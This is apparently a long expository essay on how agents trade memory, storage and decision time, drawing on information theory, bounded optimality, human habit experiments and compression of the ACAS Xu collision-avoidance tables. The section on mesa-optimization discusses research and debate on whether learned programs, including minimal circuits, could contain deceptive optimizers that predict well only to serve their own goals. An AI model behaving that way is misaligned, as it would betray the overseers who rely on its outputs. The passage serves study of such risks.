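Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. The observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, which is how the paper reconciles the theorem with the many artificial creatures that perform tasks with apparently no model inside. If every successful regulator has beliefs in this sense, ascribing beliefs to one reveals little about how it works.

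The theorem is still useful for judging what a memory leaves out. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes the memory systems of current language-model agents for drawing a single conclusion, such as what a user prefers, from noisy observations and storing it as fact. An agent that stored "this coin favours heads" would have the same memory after 11 heads as after 20. That memory is enough to decide whether to buy a ticket at 52 cents, but at 80 cents the agent should buy only after 20 heads.

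### Memory in agents that make mistakes

Wentworth's result applies to agents that choose perfectly and waste no memory, but Nayebi's requires neither. His agent acts in an environment with a finite number of hidden states and sees only observations. At some point in its history, it receives a test consisting of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, and bets on whether the actions will produce one of those results. The bet does not affect the environment. The agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

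Two histories can end with the same observation, so that an agent can tell them apart only by its memory. Suppose the event it bets on has a 75% chance of happening after the first history and a 25% chance after the second. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, or with the same probabilities if it randomizes. Averaged over the two histories, it wins half the time. An ideal agent wins three quarters of the time, so the limited agent's regret is one third.

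In general, suppose the two chances lie at least γ above and below one half. Let q be the probability that the evaluation draws a pair of histories that the agent's memory merges, together with a test that separates them in this way. Nayebi proves that the average regret is at least

q · 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.25, an agent whose average regret is 2% has a q of at most 6%. The bound also applies to agents that act partly at random.

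The result depends on which bets the evaluation contains. If every bet is close to a coin toss, or if the same answer is nearly always right, an agent can achieve low regret without memory by always giving the same answer. The theorem also shows only which distinctions memory must keep, so an agent that recorded its entire history would satisfy it. Nayebi further assumes that memory keeps only the distinctions the tests require, and shows that any two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests then have the same memory states, apart from their labels.

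Even-odds bets cannot reveal the whole posterior. An agent that has seen 11 heads and one that has seen 20 should both bet on heads. Nayebi proves that even a perfect agent's answers to such bets do not, in general, determine the underlying probabilities. To recover them, he varies the odds, much as the ticket seller varies the price. The agent chooses between winning if the event happens and winning a lottery with a known chance. If the evaluator repeats this with K evenly spaced lotteries and the average regret is δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

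2δ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this bound to 0.15, so the method is precise only when the agent is very competent.

Nayebi also considers environments that switch between hidden regimes, where the right bet in one regime is wrong in another. A competent agent's memory must then track the regime. He compares the persistent variables that do this to emotions, but makes no claim about subjective experience. With two regimes, a one-bit flag would satisfy the theorem, so the comparison suggests more than the theorem requires.

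### When the full posterior does not fit

The coin flips are unusually easy to summarize. A million flips need only 20 bits if the agent knows how many flips there were. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) describes a theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois, which implies that useful summaries of this kind exist only when the data come from a restricted class of probability distributions. In more complex settings, the exact summary may keep growing with the data.

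Practical systems therefore approximate the belief state, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats their learned memory as such an approximation, limited by capacity and data. Some systems compress their history into a state that they update at every step, while others keep a list of past inputs, search an external store or maintain a record of places and objects.

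A rough approximation can be surprisingly good. Suppose the price of the ticket is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1:

| What the agent remembers | Memory | Average profit per ticket offered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 12.5 cents |
| Whether there were at least 11 heads | 1 bit | 15.3 cents |
| Which of four ranges the count fell in | 2 bits | 16.1 cents |
| The exact count | about 4.4 bits | 16.3 cents |

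The first bit provides three quarters of the benefit of remembering the count, and two bits provide about 94%. This kind of trade-off is the subject of rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory concerned with how few bits can keep the average error below a given level, or how small the error can be with a given number of bits.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply the theory to an agent that has to learn how its environment works. The agent learns its model from observation, so the model takes up carried memory. They measure a simplified model's error by how inaccurate its estimates of the value of actions are, not by how many facts it omits. In their example, the environment has N independent parts, and the rewards in part n are at most 1/n. An agent that can retain only R bits should learn the first few parts and ignore the rest.

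The ignored parts may together matter a lot, even though each contributes little. With 1,000 parts, the first ten could contribute up to 2.9 points of reward per step and the other 990 up to 4.6. The agent is right to start with the most valuable parts, but it may still lose more than half of the available reward.

Their algorithm draws a possible environment from the agent's current beliefs, simplifies it, follows the best policy for the simplified version and then updates the beliefs. Over K episodes of H steps each, the expected total loss compared with optimal behaviour is at most

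√(ΓKR) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R).

Here D(R) is the smallest error achievable with R bits, and Γ limits how much reward the agent gives up for each bit it learns. The first term is the reward lost while learning, which becomes negligible per episode as K grows. The second is the reward lost permanently by using a simplified model. More capacity raises the first term and lowers the second.

The bound assumes that a finite Γ exists, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave for future work. Their algorithm also keeps the full history and updates beliefs about the full environment before simplifying. R therefore limits only the information in the model the agent plans with, while the agent as a whole carries much more.

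An agent that plans also needs memory for the plan. Tamborski and Abel (2025), in *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated agent 500 units of memory to divide between its world model and its plan. The model used one unit for each remembered transition, a record of what one action did in one state. The plan used one unit for each state in the tree of possible futures that the agent built while planning. The agent had to walk along a corridor with four goals, and the more distant goals were worth more. It learned from recorded routes to the goals, sometimes mixed with random movements, and could store only a random selection of this data.

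When the plan had too little memory, the agent could not plan as far as a goal, and its score stayed near zero. The agent lacked the transitions that made up the route when the model had too little memory. For every set of recordings that included a route to a goal, performance averaged over 20 runs peaked when memory was split roughly evenly between the plan and the model. When the recordings contained only random movements, the agent always got the lowest possible score.

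The even split partly depends on the choice of units, since a transition and a state in the tree may not take the same number of bits. An agent that chose which transitions to keep, instead of sampling them at random, might also need less memory for its model. More generally, a bigger world model can make an agent worse if it leaves too little memory for using the model.

In a second experiment, the agent had no explicit model and used a small neural network to estimate the value of its actions. Two kinds of object in its world swapped values every 150,000 steps. One part of the network held lasting knowledge and the other adapted to current conditions. With an even split, the agent earned about 0.2 points per step. With only 10% of the network given to lasting knowledge, it earned about 0.3. With a much larger network, it earned about 0.3 under every split, so the division mattered only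 when capacity was scarce.

### Compressing the policy instead

An agent short of memory can also simplify its policy directly. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested whether people do this. They define a policy's complexity as the mutual information between states and actions, which is the number of bits the action reveals about the current state. If three equally common images each require a different key, a perfect policy has a complexity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If two of the images share a key, the complexity falls to 0.9 bits, and if all three share one, it falls to zero.

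This limit applies to information about the present state, so it is not quite a limit on carried memory. The mathematics is the same, however. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* describes the framework as rate-distortion theory applied to choosing actions. The best policy under the limit chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

P(a) · exp(βQ(s, a)),

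where Q(s, a) is the expected reward, P(a) is how often the agent chooses that action overall, and β rises with capacity. An agent with little capacity therefore falls back on its most frequent actions.

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they tended to press the common image's key, although the other wrong key was just as likely to earn a reward. In another task, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key. For those two images, people preferred the shared key, even though both correct keys always earned a reward.

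Standard models of reinforcement learning, including one with a separate working memory, do not predict these preferences. The effects were small, at about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations in the first task and just over 0.3 in the second. They are evidence for a compressed policy, not a compressed world model, because a habit of pressing the most useful key does not describe how the images and rewards are related.

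Carried memory can further reduce the information such a policy needs. In *Policy compression*, Lai (2024) reports that people group actions into chunks when one regularly follows another. Remembering the last action then lets them earn the same reward while knowing less about the current state.

The last of the three tasks cut the time for each response from two seconds to one. Two of the images shared a correct key, and under time pressure people pressed it more often for the third image, where it was not the best choice. Their policies became less complex and they earned less. Lai and Gershman propose that this happens because people decode each action from a compressed code, so an action that needs fewer bits takes less time to choose.

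## A limit on decision time

Suppose now that storage is unlimited, both for the program and for what the agent carries forward, but the agent must act within a fixed number of steps of receiving an input. A lookup table is often the obvious choice because it replaces a long calculation with one retrieval. It is not the obvious choice if the calculation is short, or if the table is so large that finding the right row takes longer than calculating the answer.

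### The best program a machine can run

Decision theory usually defines a rational agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) object that no real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose when its clock ran out.

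They therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that results when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E. A program l* is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run does better:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

This accounts for delay, because V depends on what happens, including moves the program fails to make in time. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal, even if it often plays moves that a longer search would reject.

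The definition does not require the program to plan. Russell and Subramanian analyze some simple cases in which each episode ends with one action and the machine has a set of decision procedures. Procedure i takes tᵢ steps and has quality qᵢ, the average reward for its action if there is no delay. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each step reduces the reward by c, the best program is the procedure with the highest qᵢ − c·tᵢ.

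Suppose the table for the 1,000-by-1,000 grid is slightly out of date. It gives the right move 90% of the time and takes one step, while a search of the map is always right but takes a million steps. The agent should use the table if the deadline is shorter than a million steps, and the search otherwise. If there is a penalty for each step instead of a deadline, the search is better only when the penalty is less than about one ten-millionth of the value of a right move. A table without errors would be at least as good as the search under any deadline or penalty.

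If the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in turn can be better than choosing one. At the deadline, the agent takes the action recommended by the best procedure that has finished. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next two million steps, and a right move is worth 1. Using the table alone earns 0.9 on average, searching alone earns 0.5, and consulting the table and then searching earns 0.95.

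Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

### The shortest program that meets a deadline

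Let L(t) be the length of the shortest program that answers every query correctly within t steps. (Computer scientists use a similar measure for single strings, called time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity.)

L(t) stays the same or rises as the deadline gets tighter. Every program that finishes within 100 steps also finishes within 200, so tightening the deadline can only rule out programs. If there is time for one retrieval, the table meets the deadline, so L(t) is at most the length of the table plus a short retrieval routine. With less time, there may be no program that works.

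On the large grid, L is at most 125 kilobytes plus the size of the search program if the agent has a million steps. If it has time for only one retrieval, the table gives an upper bound of 250 gigabytes. The true values may be lower, because smaller programs may exist.

For some tasks, the deadline has almost no effect on L. If the large grid has no obstacles, a full table still has 10^12 entries, but the agent only needs to move sideways until it reaches the goal's column, then up or down. Choosing a move takes two comparisons, so L is at most a few dozen bytes for any deadline that leaves time for them. At the other extreme, most functions have no program much shorter than their table, even with unlimited time, so L is close to its maximum under every deadline. A tighter deadline requires a substantially longer program only if short programs exist and all of them are slow.

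### Penalties on length and on running time

Training a machine-learning system also selects among programs, and it may favour short ones or fast ones. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider what difference this makes in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a section of their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a learned program a "mesa-optimizer" if it searches for outputs that score well on some objective. A simple example is an agent that has learned to search a map for the shortest route. They hypothesize that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time favours heuristics worked out during training.

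The argument about length is the familiar one about compression. For a long and complicated maze, writing down every turn takes many bits, but a general program for finding paths through mazes is short. Training that favours short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even if the training used only one maze. This works because the maze is part of the input and doesn't count towards the program's length. If the program also had to store the maze, the list of turns might well be shorter.

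Finding good actions takes computation. The training process can do this computation in advance and build the results into the program, or it can produce a program that does it when an input arrives. A penalty on running time applies only to computation done after the input arrives, so it encourages precomputation.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the choice with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a program that can contribute x bits of its own in every situation costs f(x) of these bits. The total for each situation is then

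(P − f(x))/N + x.

Training must divide its effort among all the situations, while the program can use all of its effort on the one it is in. Search is therefore worth building if N is greater than f(x)/x. For example, if a search takes 10,000 bits to build and contributes 20 bits, it is worth building when there are more than 500 situations. If a deadline reduced its contribution to two bits and it still took 10,000 bits to build, there would have to be more than 5,000. A time limit thus makes search less useful, but it can still be worth building in a sufficiently varied environment.

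Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications. The most important one here is the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. That assumption is badly wrong for the empty grid, where one rule covers a trillion combinations of start and goal without any search.

### Must the fastest program avoid search?

The same paper proposes a speculative conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path, measures decision time. Its size is the total number of gates. The conjecture is that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

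Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had posed a related problem in *Open question*. He worried that a search for good predictors might find one that predicts well only because this serves its own goals, and that it might later stop predicting well. He hoped that a minimal circuit would not deceive in this way, because working out when to deceive takes extra computation.

Hubinger himself later argued against this hope in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. He considers tasks whose input includes training data, such as "classify this image according to these examples". The fastest way to solve many such tasks may be to run a learning algorithm on the data, which means searching for a good model and then using it. A minimal circuit for the whole set of tasks would then contain a search.

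The fastest search finds a model that is easy to find, which is likely to be a simple one and not generally the fastest. A time penalty on the circuit that runs the search therefore doesn't carry over to the models it finds, and one of those might be deceptive.

To complete the proof, Hubinger combines the tasks into one large task that starts in one of them at random. A reader pointed out that this step works for any property of a circuit, not just deception, and adds little, since a single task is already a collection of one. The result depends on the assumption that learning is the fastest method.

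Another reader doubted this, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier directly, and that having one already written would be faster than learning one each time. The fastest program might identify the task and then apply a ready-made policy. Hubinger replied that a table would eventually become impractical as the number of tasks grew. For example, he thought step-by-step descent would be hard to beat for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. The reader agreed that a table could not handle infinitely many functions, but still expected good heuristics to be faster than learning.

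Considering size and depth separately resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose the training data take up 1,000 bits and the answer is yes or no. A complete table has 2^1,000 rows, so a circuit that stores it row by row is impossibly large, but it is not very deep. With two-input gates, it needs at most 11 layers to check whether the input matches each row and another 1,000 to combine the results, or 1,011 in total. A learning algorithm that adjusts its model 100 times, using 11 layers for each adjustment, needs 1,100. Hubinger's argument is therefore much more convincing for the smallest circuit than for the shallowest.

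Circuit size measures more than time, however. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a 2022 post, Hubinger notes that the number of gates is also a kind of description length. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore favors short descriptions as well as speed, and the preference for short descriptions rules out the lookup table.

### The cost of retrieval

In the same post, Hubinger says that a strong enough penalty on time produces a table that memorizes everything. A reader objected that a table is not always faster. A circuit can tell whether a binary number is odd by reading only the last digit, whereas finding one of N rows in a table takes a number of steps proportional to log₂ N. Hubinger answered that he was assuming a function that takes longer to compute than to look up, which he thought was true of any realistic task.

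For the grid with obstacles, finding one of the table's 10^12 rows takes about 40 successive two-way choices, far fewer than the million steps needed to search the grid.

The gap would be smaller if every cell had its own processor, because a search could then mark every cell at a given distance from the goal at the same time. Its decision time would depend on the length of the route. Crossing the open grid from corner to corner would take 1,998 steps, but a maze that wound back and forth through the whole grid could still take about half a million.

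The same reader also noted that a signal can reach only a limited volume in a given time, and that this volume grows with the cube of the time. Because each row takes up space, the time needed to reach the farthest of N rows grows at least as fast as the cube root of N. If the memory produces heat in proportion to N, it has to be spread out more, because heat escapes only through the surface. The time then grows with the square root of N.

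The table for an n-by-n grid has n⁴ rows, so under the square-root rule its retrieval time grows in proportion to n². The number of steps in an ordinary search grows at the same rate. If each search step takes a fixed time, the table's speed advantage eventually stops growing as the grid gets bigger. On the 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the table is still much faster because a signal passes from one memory cell to the next in far less time than a processor takes to complete a search step.

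Time pressure can also simplify a world model without replacing it with a table. Hubinger describes a simulation of balls bouncing in a box, trained on examples in which balls collide only with their close neighbours. The shortest program applies one general rule to every pair of balls. A faster program checks only neighbours, so 1,000 balls with six neighbours each need 3,000 checks instead of 499,500. The faster program still computes what happens when two balls meet, but it fails once the balls begin to mix.

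### Who pays for precomputation

Bounded optimality doesn't count the work of preparing a program, which can be substantial, because V measures only what happens once the program is running.

Filling the table for the large grid takes about 10^12 steps. Each query then takes one step instead of up to a million. The total work is equal after Q queries if

10^12 + Q = 10^6 · Q,

which gives a Q of about one million. The table has a trillion entries, so it pays for itself by the time the agent has used at most one in a million of them, because each search made while filling it supplies a million entries.

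If a typical search reaches the agent after covering half the grid, the break-even point rises to about two million queries. If the obstacles move and the whole table needs rebuilding, the count of queries toward break-even restarts from zero. A table that needs rebuilding after every 100,000 queries would take more total work than searching each time.

In the 2014 pathfinding competition described earlier, the program that stored its answers took about eight days to prepare and was about 14.4 milliseconds faster per query than the one that searched. It would have to answer about 48 million queries to make up the preparation time.

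When a deadline is strict, the right measure is the time each decision takes, not total work. A robot that has to move within a thousand steps can't use a million-step search, even if searching takes less work overall. Its owner might reasonably build a table that never reaches the break-even point.

### People under time pressure

Hubinger also suggests that the human brain resembles a machine with plenty of memory and a slow processor. It can keep a lot of information readily available, but it is slow at long chains of computation. If so, we would expect people to rely more on stored responses when they have less time.

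Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tested this with 22 people, who learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols and practised 4,000 times over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, participants learned the new arrangement in 44 attempts on average, compared with 40 in a condition with almost no practice beforehand, so the long practice seemed to have left no habit.

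Limiting preparation time revealed a tendency to press the old key. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment up to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, participants guessed. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they usually pressed the new one. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, presses of the old key were 25 percentage points more common than in the comparison condition.

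Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the old response is ready first and the new one replaces it a little later. Russell and Subramanian recommend the same arrangement for an uncertain deadline, except that here the quick answer is wrong. In a second experiment, 14 people practised 20,000 times over 20 days, and they pressed the old key under time pressure even more often. In the model, this happens mainly because retrieval is faster, not because the habit is stronger.

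However, the new arrangement of keys is also a table with four rows, so participants could press the right key without working out any consequences. The experiment therefore shows an old entry overriding a recent one, but it doesn't show that a table would override a world model.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared this test with one that depends more on consequences. Two groups practised the same responses to pictures 1,440 times over six days, earning rewards in a game. One group of 28 people then had to use new responses to some of the pictures. The other group, of 29, learned that one reward had lost its value and that they should stop responding to the pictures that led to it.

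As expected, old responses in the first group fell by 19 percentage points when preparation time increased from 0.2–0.5 seconds to 0.5–0.8 seconds. In the second group, responses for the worthless reward rose slightly with more time. But people with less time also responded less often for the reward that was still valuable. A measure of habit that adjusts for this fell from 0.38 to 0.32 between the same two ranges. Time pressure therefore had a much smaller effect when people had to take the outcome into account.

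A short deadline does not always make people follow a habit, either. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people 600 milliseconds for each key press. A hidden sequence of 12 presses repeated until it became automatic. Occasionally, participants could choose between the next key in the sequence and another key, one of which earned a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. They used the habit when it led to the better key and suppressed it otherwise. This did not require planning, because the better keys stayed the same throughout and people could also remember them.

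The clearest evidence about planning comes from *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016). Participants made two choices in a row to reach one of four final states, only one of which contained a reward. Each choice usually led to one state but led to another 30% of the time. The reward moved about every five rounds. Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another 15 had 700 milliseconds.

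The rare transitions show how far ahead a participant plans. After finding the reward, a full planner works out which first choice is most likely to lead back to the same final state. Someone who plans only one step ahead tries to return to the intermediate state and relies on a stored estimate of its value. Someone who acts purely from habit repeats the first choice because a reward followed it.

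| Transitions in the rewarded round | Full planning | One step, then a stored value | Stored value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeat first choice | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning, with no pure habit, fitted the first choices best. The group limited to 700 milliseconds relied more on one-step planning. At the second choice, with only one step left to plan, stored values had a weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other.

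The groups were small, and one-step planning was no more evident in the hurried group after rounds without a reward, which did not fit the pattern. Still, the results suggest that people with less time keep using a world model but plan fewer steps ahead. Relying entirely on stored values would have worked badly in this task because the reward moved every few rounds and the values soon went out of date.

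In a more stable environment, practice could have a similar effect without a deadline. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* models an agent that keeps planning only while the expected improvement in its choice is worth the time. As the agent gains experience, its stored estimates become more accurate and further planning is less likely to change its choice. It therefore gradually searches less far ahead and shifts from planning to habit.

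## Limits on storage and time together

Suppose the agent on the 1,000-by-1,000 grid has 100 megabytes of storage and 10,000 steps for each decision. The 250-gigabyte table of first moves doesn't fit, and searching the map can take up to a million steps. But the map uses very little of the storage, so the agent can use the rest to shorten the search.

One way is to choose 16 cells as landmarks and store the length of the shortest route from every cell to each landmark. No route is longer than a million steps, so each length takes 20 bits, and the 16 million lengths take 40 megabytes.

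The agent can use the stored lengths to calculate a minimum distance to the goal. If a landmark is 900 steps from the agent and 300 from the goal, the agent must be at least 600 steps from the goal, since otherwise it could reach the landmark sooner by going through the goal. Each landmark gives a minimum, and the agent uses the largest. It then searches outward from its own cell, always continuing from the cell with the smallest sum of steps taken so far and minimum steps remaining. It never has to examine a cell where this sum is greater than the length of the shortest route.

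For example, suppose the goal is 300 cells due east across open ground and a landmark lies further east in the same row. An ordinary search examines all of the roughly 180,000 cells within 300 steps. With the landmark, any step out of the row raises the sum, so the agent examines only the 301 cells in the row. A landmark equally far from the agent and the goal doesn't help, because it gives a minimum of zero. With 16 landmarks, at least one is likely to be useful, but some searches may still miss the deadline.

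Each landmark adds 2.5 megabytes, so a designer can choose almost any design between the original two. With no landmarks, the agent does a plain search. If every cell is a landmark, the lengths take 2.5 terabytes and the agent doesn't need to search, because it can step to the neighbour nearest the goal.

The landmark design also falls between the other two in how well it handles changes to the obstacles. A new obstacle can only make routes longer, so the stored minimums remain true and the search still finds the shortest route. If an obstacle disappears, some minimums may be too high and the agent may miss a shorter route. Repairing the minimums takes at most 16 searches of the grid, compared with up to a million for the full table.

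### Hellman's trade-off

In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman published a trade-off between storage and time for inverting a function, which means finding an input that produces a given output. If there are N possible inputs, a program can try them all, which takes up to N steps and almost no storage. It can also look up the answer in a table with N entries. Hellman's method uses M stored entries and T steps, where

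T · M² = N².

In the preparation, the program computes long chains. For each chain, it starts with an input, applies the function, turns the output into a new input by a fixed rule, and repeats. It stores only the two ends of each chain. To invert an output, it continues the chain from that output until it reaches a stored end, then recomputes that chain from its start until it reaches the input that produced the output.

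With a trillion inputs, storing 100 million entries reduces the time to 100 million steps, and both numbers are a ten-thousandth of what the extreme designs need. Ten times as much storage would make the method a hundred times faster. The preparation still takes about a trillion steps, and the method misses some inputs because chains overlap.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers had to meet limits on both storage and time.

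They began with a world model that gives the probabilities of how two aircraft will move after each recommendation. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, published simplified systems that follow the same procedure. In their horizontal system, each aircraft has three possible turn rates, so every recommendation has nine possible outcomes. The reward function penalizes near-collisions, but also unnecessary alerts and changes of direction. A computer then scores every action in every state by repeating the update

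Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle. Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. Once the scores are in a table, the aircraft only has to look up its state and take the action with the highest score.

For ACAS Xu, the state consists of the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation and the previous recommendation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that a table covering these states takes hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing states where the scores vary smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took over two gigabytes. Certifying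 new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version that could run on existing ones. There was no formal size limit, but anything under 120 megabytes would have been small enough.

Storing only the best action for each state would have taken three bits per state, or 45 megabytes. But the system also needs the scores, which show how much worse the other actions are. Its sensors are imprecise, so it averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each one.

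In an earlier paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried "folding" the table, merging parts that were nearly identical or mirror images of each other. The most faithful version took up 813 megabytes and changed the best action in 0.3% of states. The smallest took up 173 megabytes, which was still too large, and changed it in 12%.

A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took only 2.4 megabytes and changed the best action in 2% of states. Training achieved this by putting extra weight on errors that could alter which action scored highest. In states that called for a turn, the extra weight raised the network's agreement with the table to 90–94%, from only 72–74% with an ordinary measure of error.

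However, the network took 50 times as long as the table. One run took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but aircraft computers are slower, and with up to 30 intruders the system might need hundreds of runs every second. Removing connections did not save enough time, and the error rate had doubled by the time 60% were gone.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore replaced the network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five possible previous recommendations and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one runs for each query. Together they take up about as much space as the large network, but they are 3% faster than the table. This design is partly a lookup table, with 45 rows that each contain a small network.

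The two papers also simulated millions of encounters. The table of scores led to a near-collision in about 1.5 of every 10,000.

| Design | Storage | Time per query, relative to the table | Near-collisions, relative to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of scores | over 2 GB | 1 | – |
| Folded table, most faithful | 813 MB | about 1.3 | the same |
| Folded table, smallest | 173 MB | about 1.3 | 0.5% more |
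| One large network | 2.4 MB | 50 | 18% fewer |
| 45 small networks, first version | about 2 MB | 0.97 | 25% more |
| 45 small networks, final version | about 2 MB | 0.97 | 1% fewer |

(The comparison for the small networks uses an updated table.)

A network can do better than the table it copies because the table rounds every situation to the nearest stored state, while the network's answers vary smoothly between those states. In one simulated encounter, this difference led to an alert seven seconds earlier than the table's and avoided a near-collision.

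The first set of small networks did worse partly because networks reproduce abrupt jumps badly, and the table had one where it penalized ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The designers removed this penalty from the training data and had the system calculate it during flight by projecting both aircraft forward in straight lines. They also trained the networks to match the table's choices after the system's in-flight adjustments. The final version gave fewer alerts than the table, but it reversed the direction of its advice in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

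### Why the aircraft does not carry the world model

The world model itself is small. In the simplified systems it consists of a few equations, which would easily fit into 120 megabytes. But working out the scores from it took a few minutes, and the aircraft has one second.

The aircraft could look ahead only from its current situation, but the number of possible futures grows quickly. Five actions with nine outcomes each give 45 futures after one second, 91,125 after three seconds and about 3 × 10^16 after ten. A program can avoid this growth by merging futures that lead to the same state, but it then does much of the computation needed to fill in the table.

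There was too little time to solve the model in flight and too little storage for the full table. The networks that met both limits are a compressed policy. They contain scores for actions, not a description of how aircraft move. Except for the straight-line projection, the world model stayed on the designers' computers.

If the designers discover that intruders turn more sharply than they assumed, they have to change the model, recalculate the table and retrain the networks, rather than just change a number in the aircraft. Retraining the 45 small networks takes about a day.

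### Errors that simulations miss

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for collisions by working backwards. They started from situations in which the aircraft were already too close, calculated where each could have been a second earlier, and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led from those earlier positions to the later ones. They repeated this until they reached a position outside the system's range, where an encounter could have begun. To limit the number of cases, they rounded the networks' inputs, then replayed the encounters they found with unrounded inputs.

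The researchers assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, they found unsafe encounters within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised it to turn back. They could prove the rounded version safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but the system was meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards, and they found another near-collision at 964.

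Random simulations would have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft were approaching each other vertically as well, only about one encounter in 20 million was a near-collision.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show how many of the failures came from compression. At least one failure probably did not come from the original policy. Just before that near-collision, the advice switched from a left turn to a right turn as the intruder's bearing passed from −180° to 180°. These bearings are the same direction, but they are far apart as inputs to a network.

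More recent evidence suggests that average accuracy hides the most important errors. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where no turn was necessary, but in only 57–70% of states where one was. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between versions of the table, since theirs had about 450 million states and the networks' training table had 120 million. The researchers also found that their tables broke some of the safety rules that others had proved for a few of the networks, so a perfect copy of the tables would break those rules too.

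Proofs of safety exist for simpler systems. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their simplified horizontal networks avoid near-collisions if both aircraft fly at fixed speeds and turn exactly as the model assumes. The proof failed when they let the turn rates vary even slightly, but it succeeded after they retrained the networks to give more alerts.

### Compression without errors

A program can also combine storage and time by using a network for most answers and a table for the network's mistakes. It checks the table first and runs the network only if the current state is missing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such hybrids for open-source systems like those of Julian and Kochenderfer. The networks alone were right in 99.7% of states for horizontal turns and 97.8% for climbing and descending. With the tables of exceptions, the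 hybrids were right in every stored state and took about 5 and 234 megabytes, respectively.

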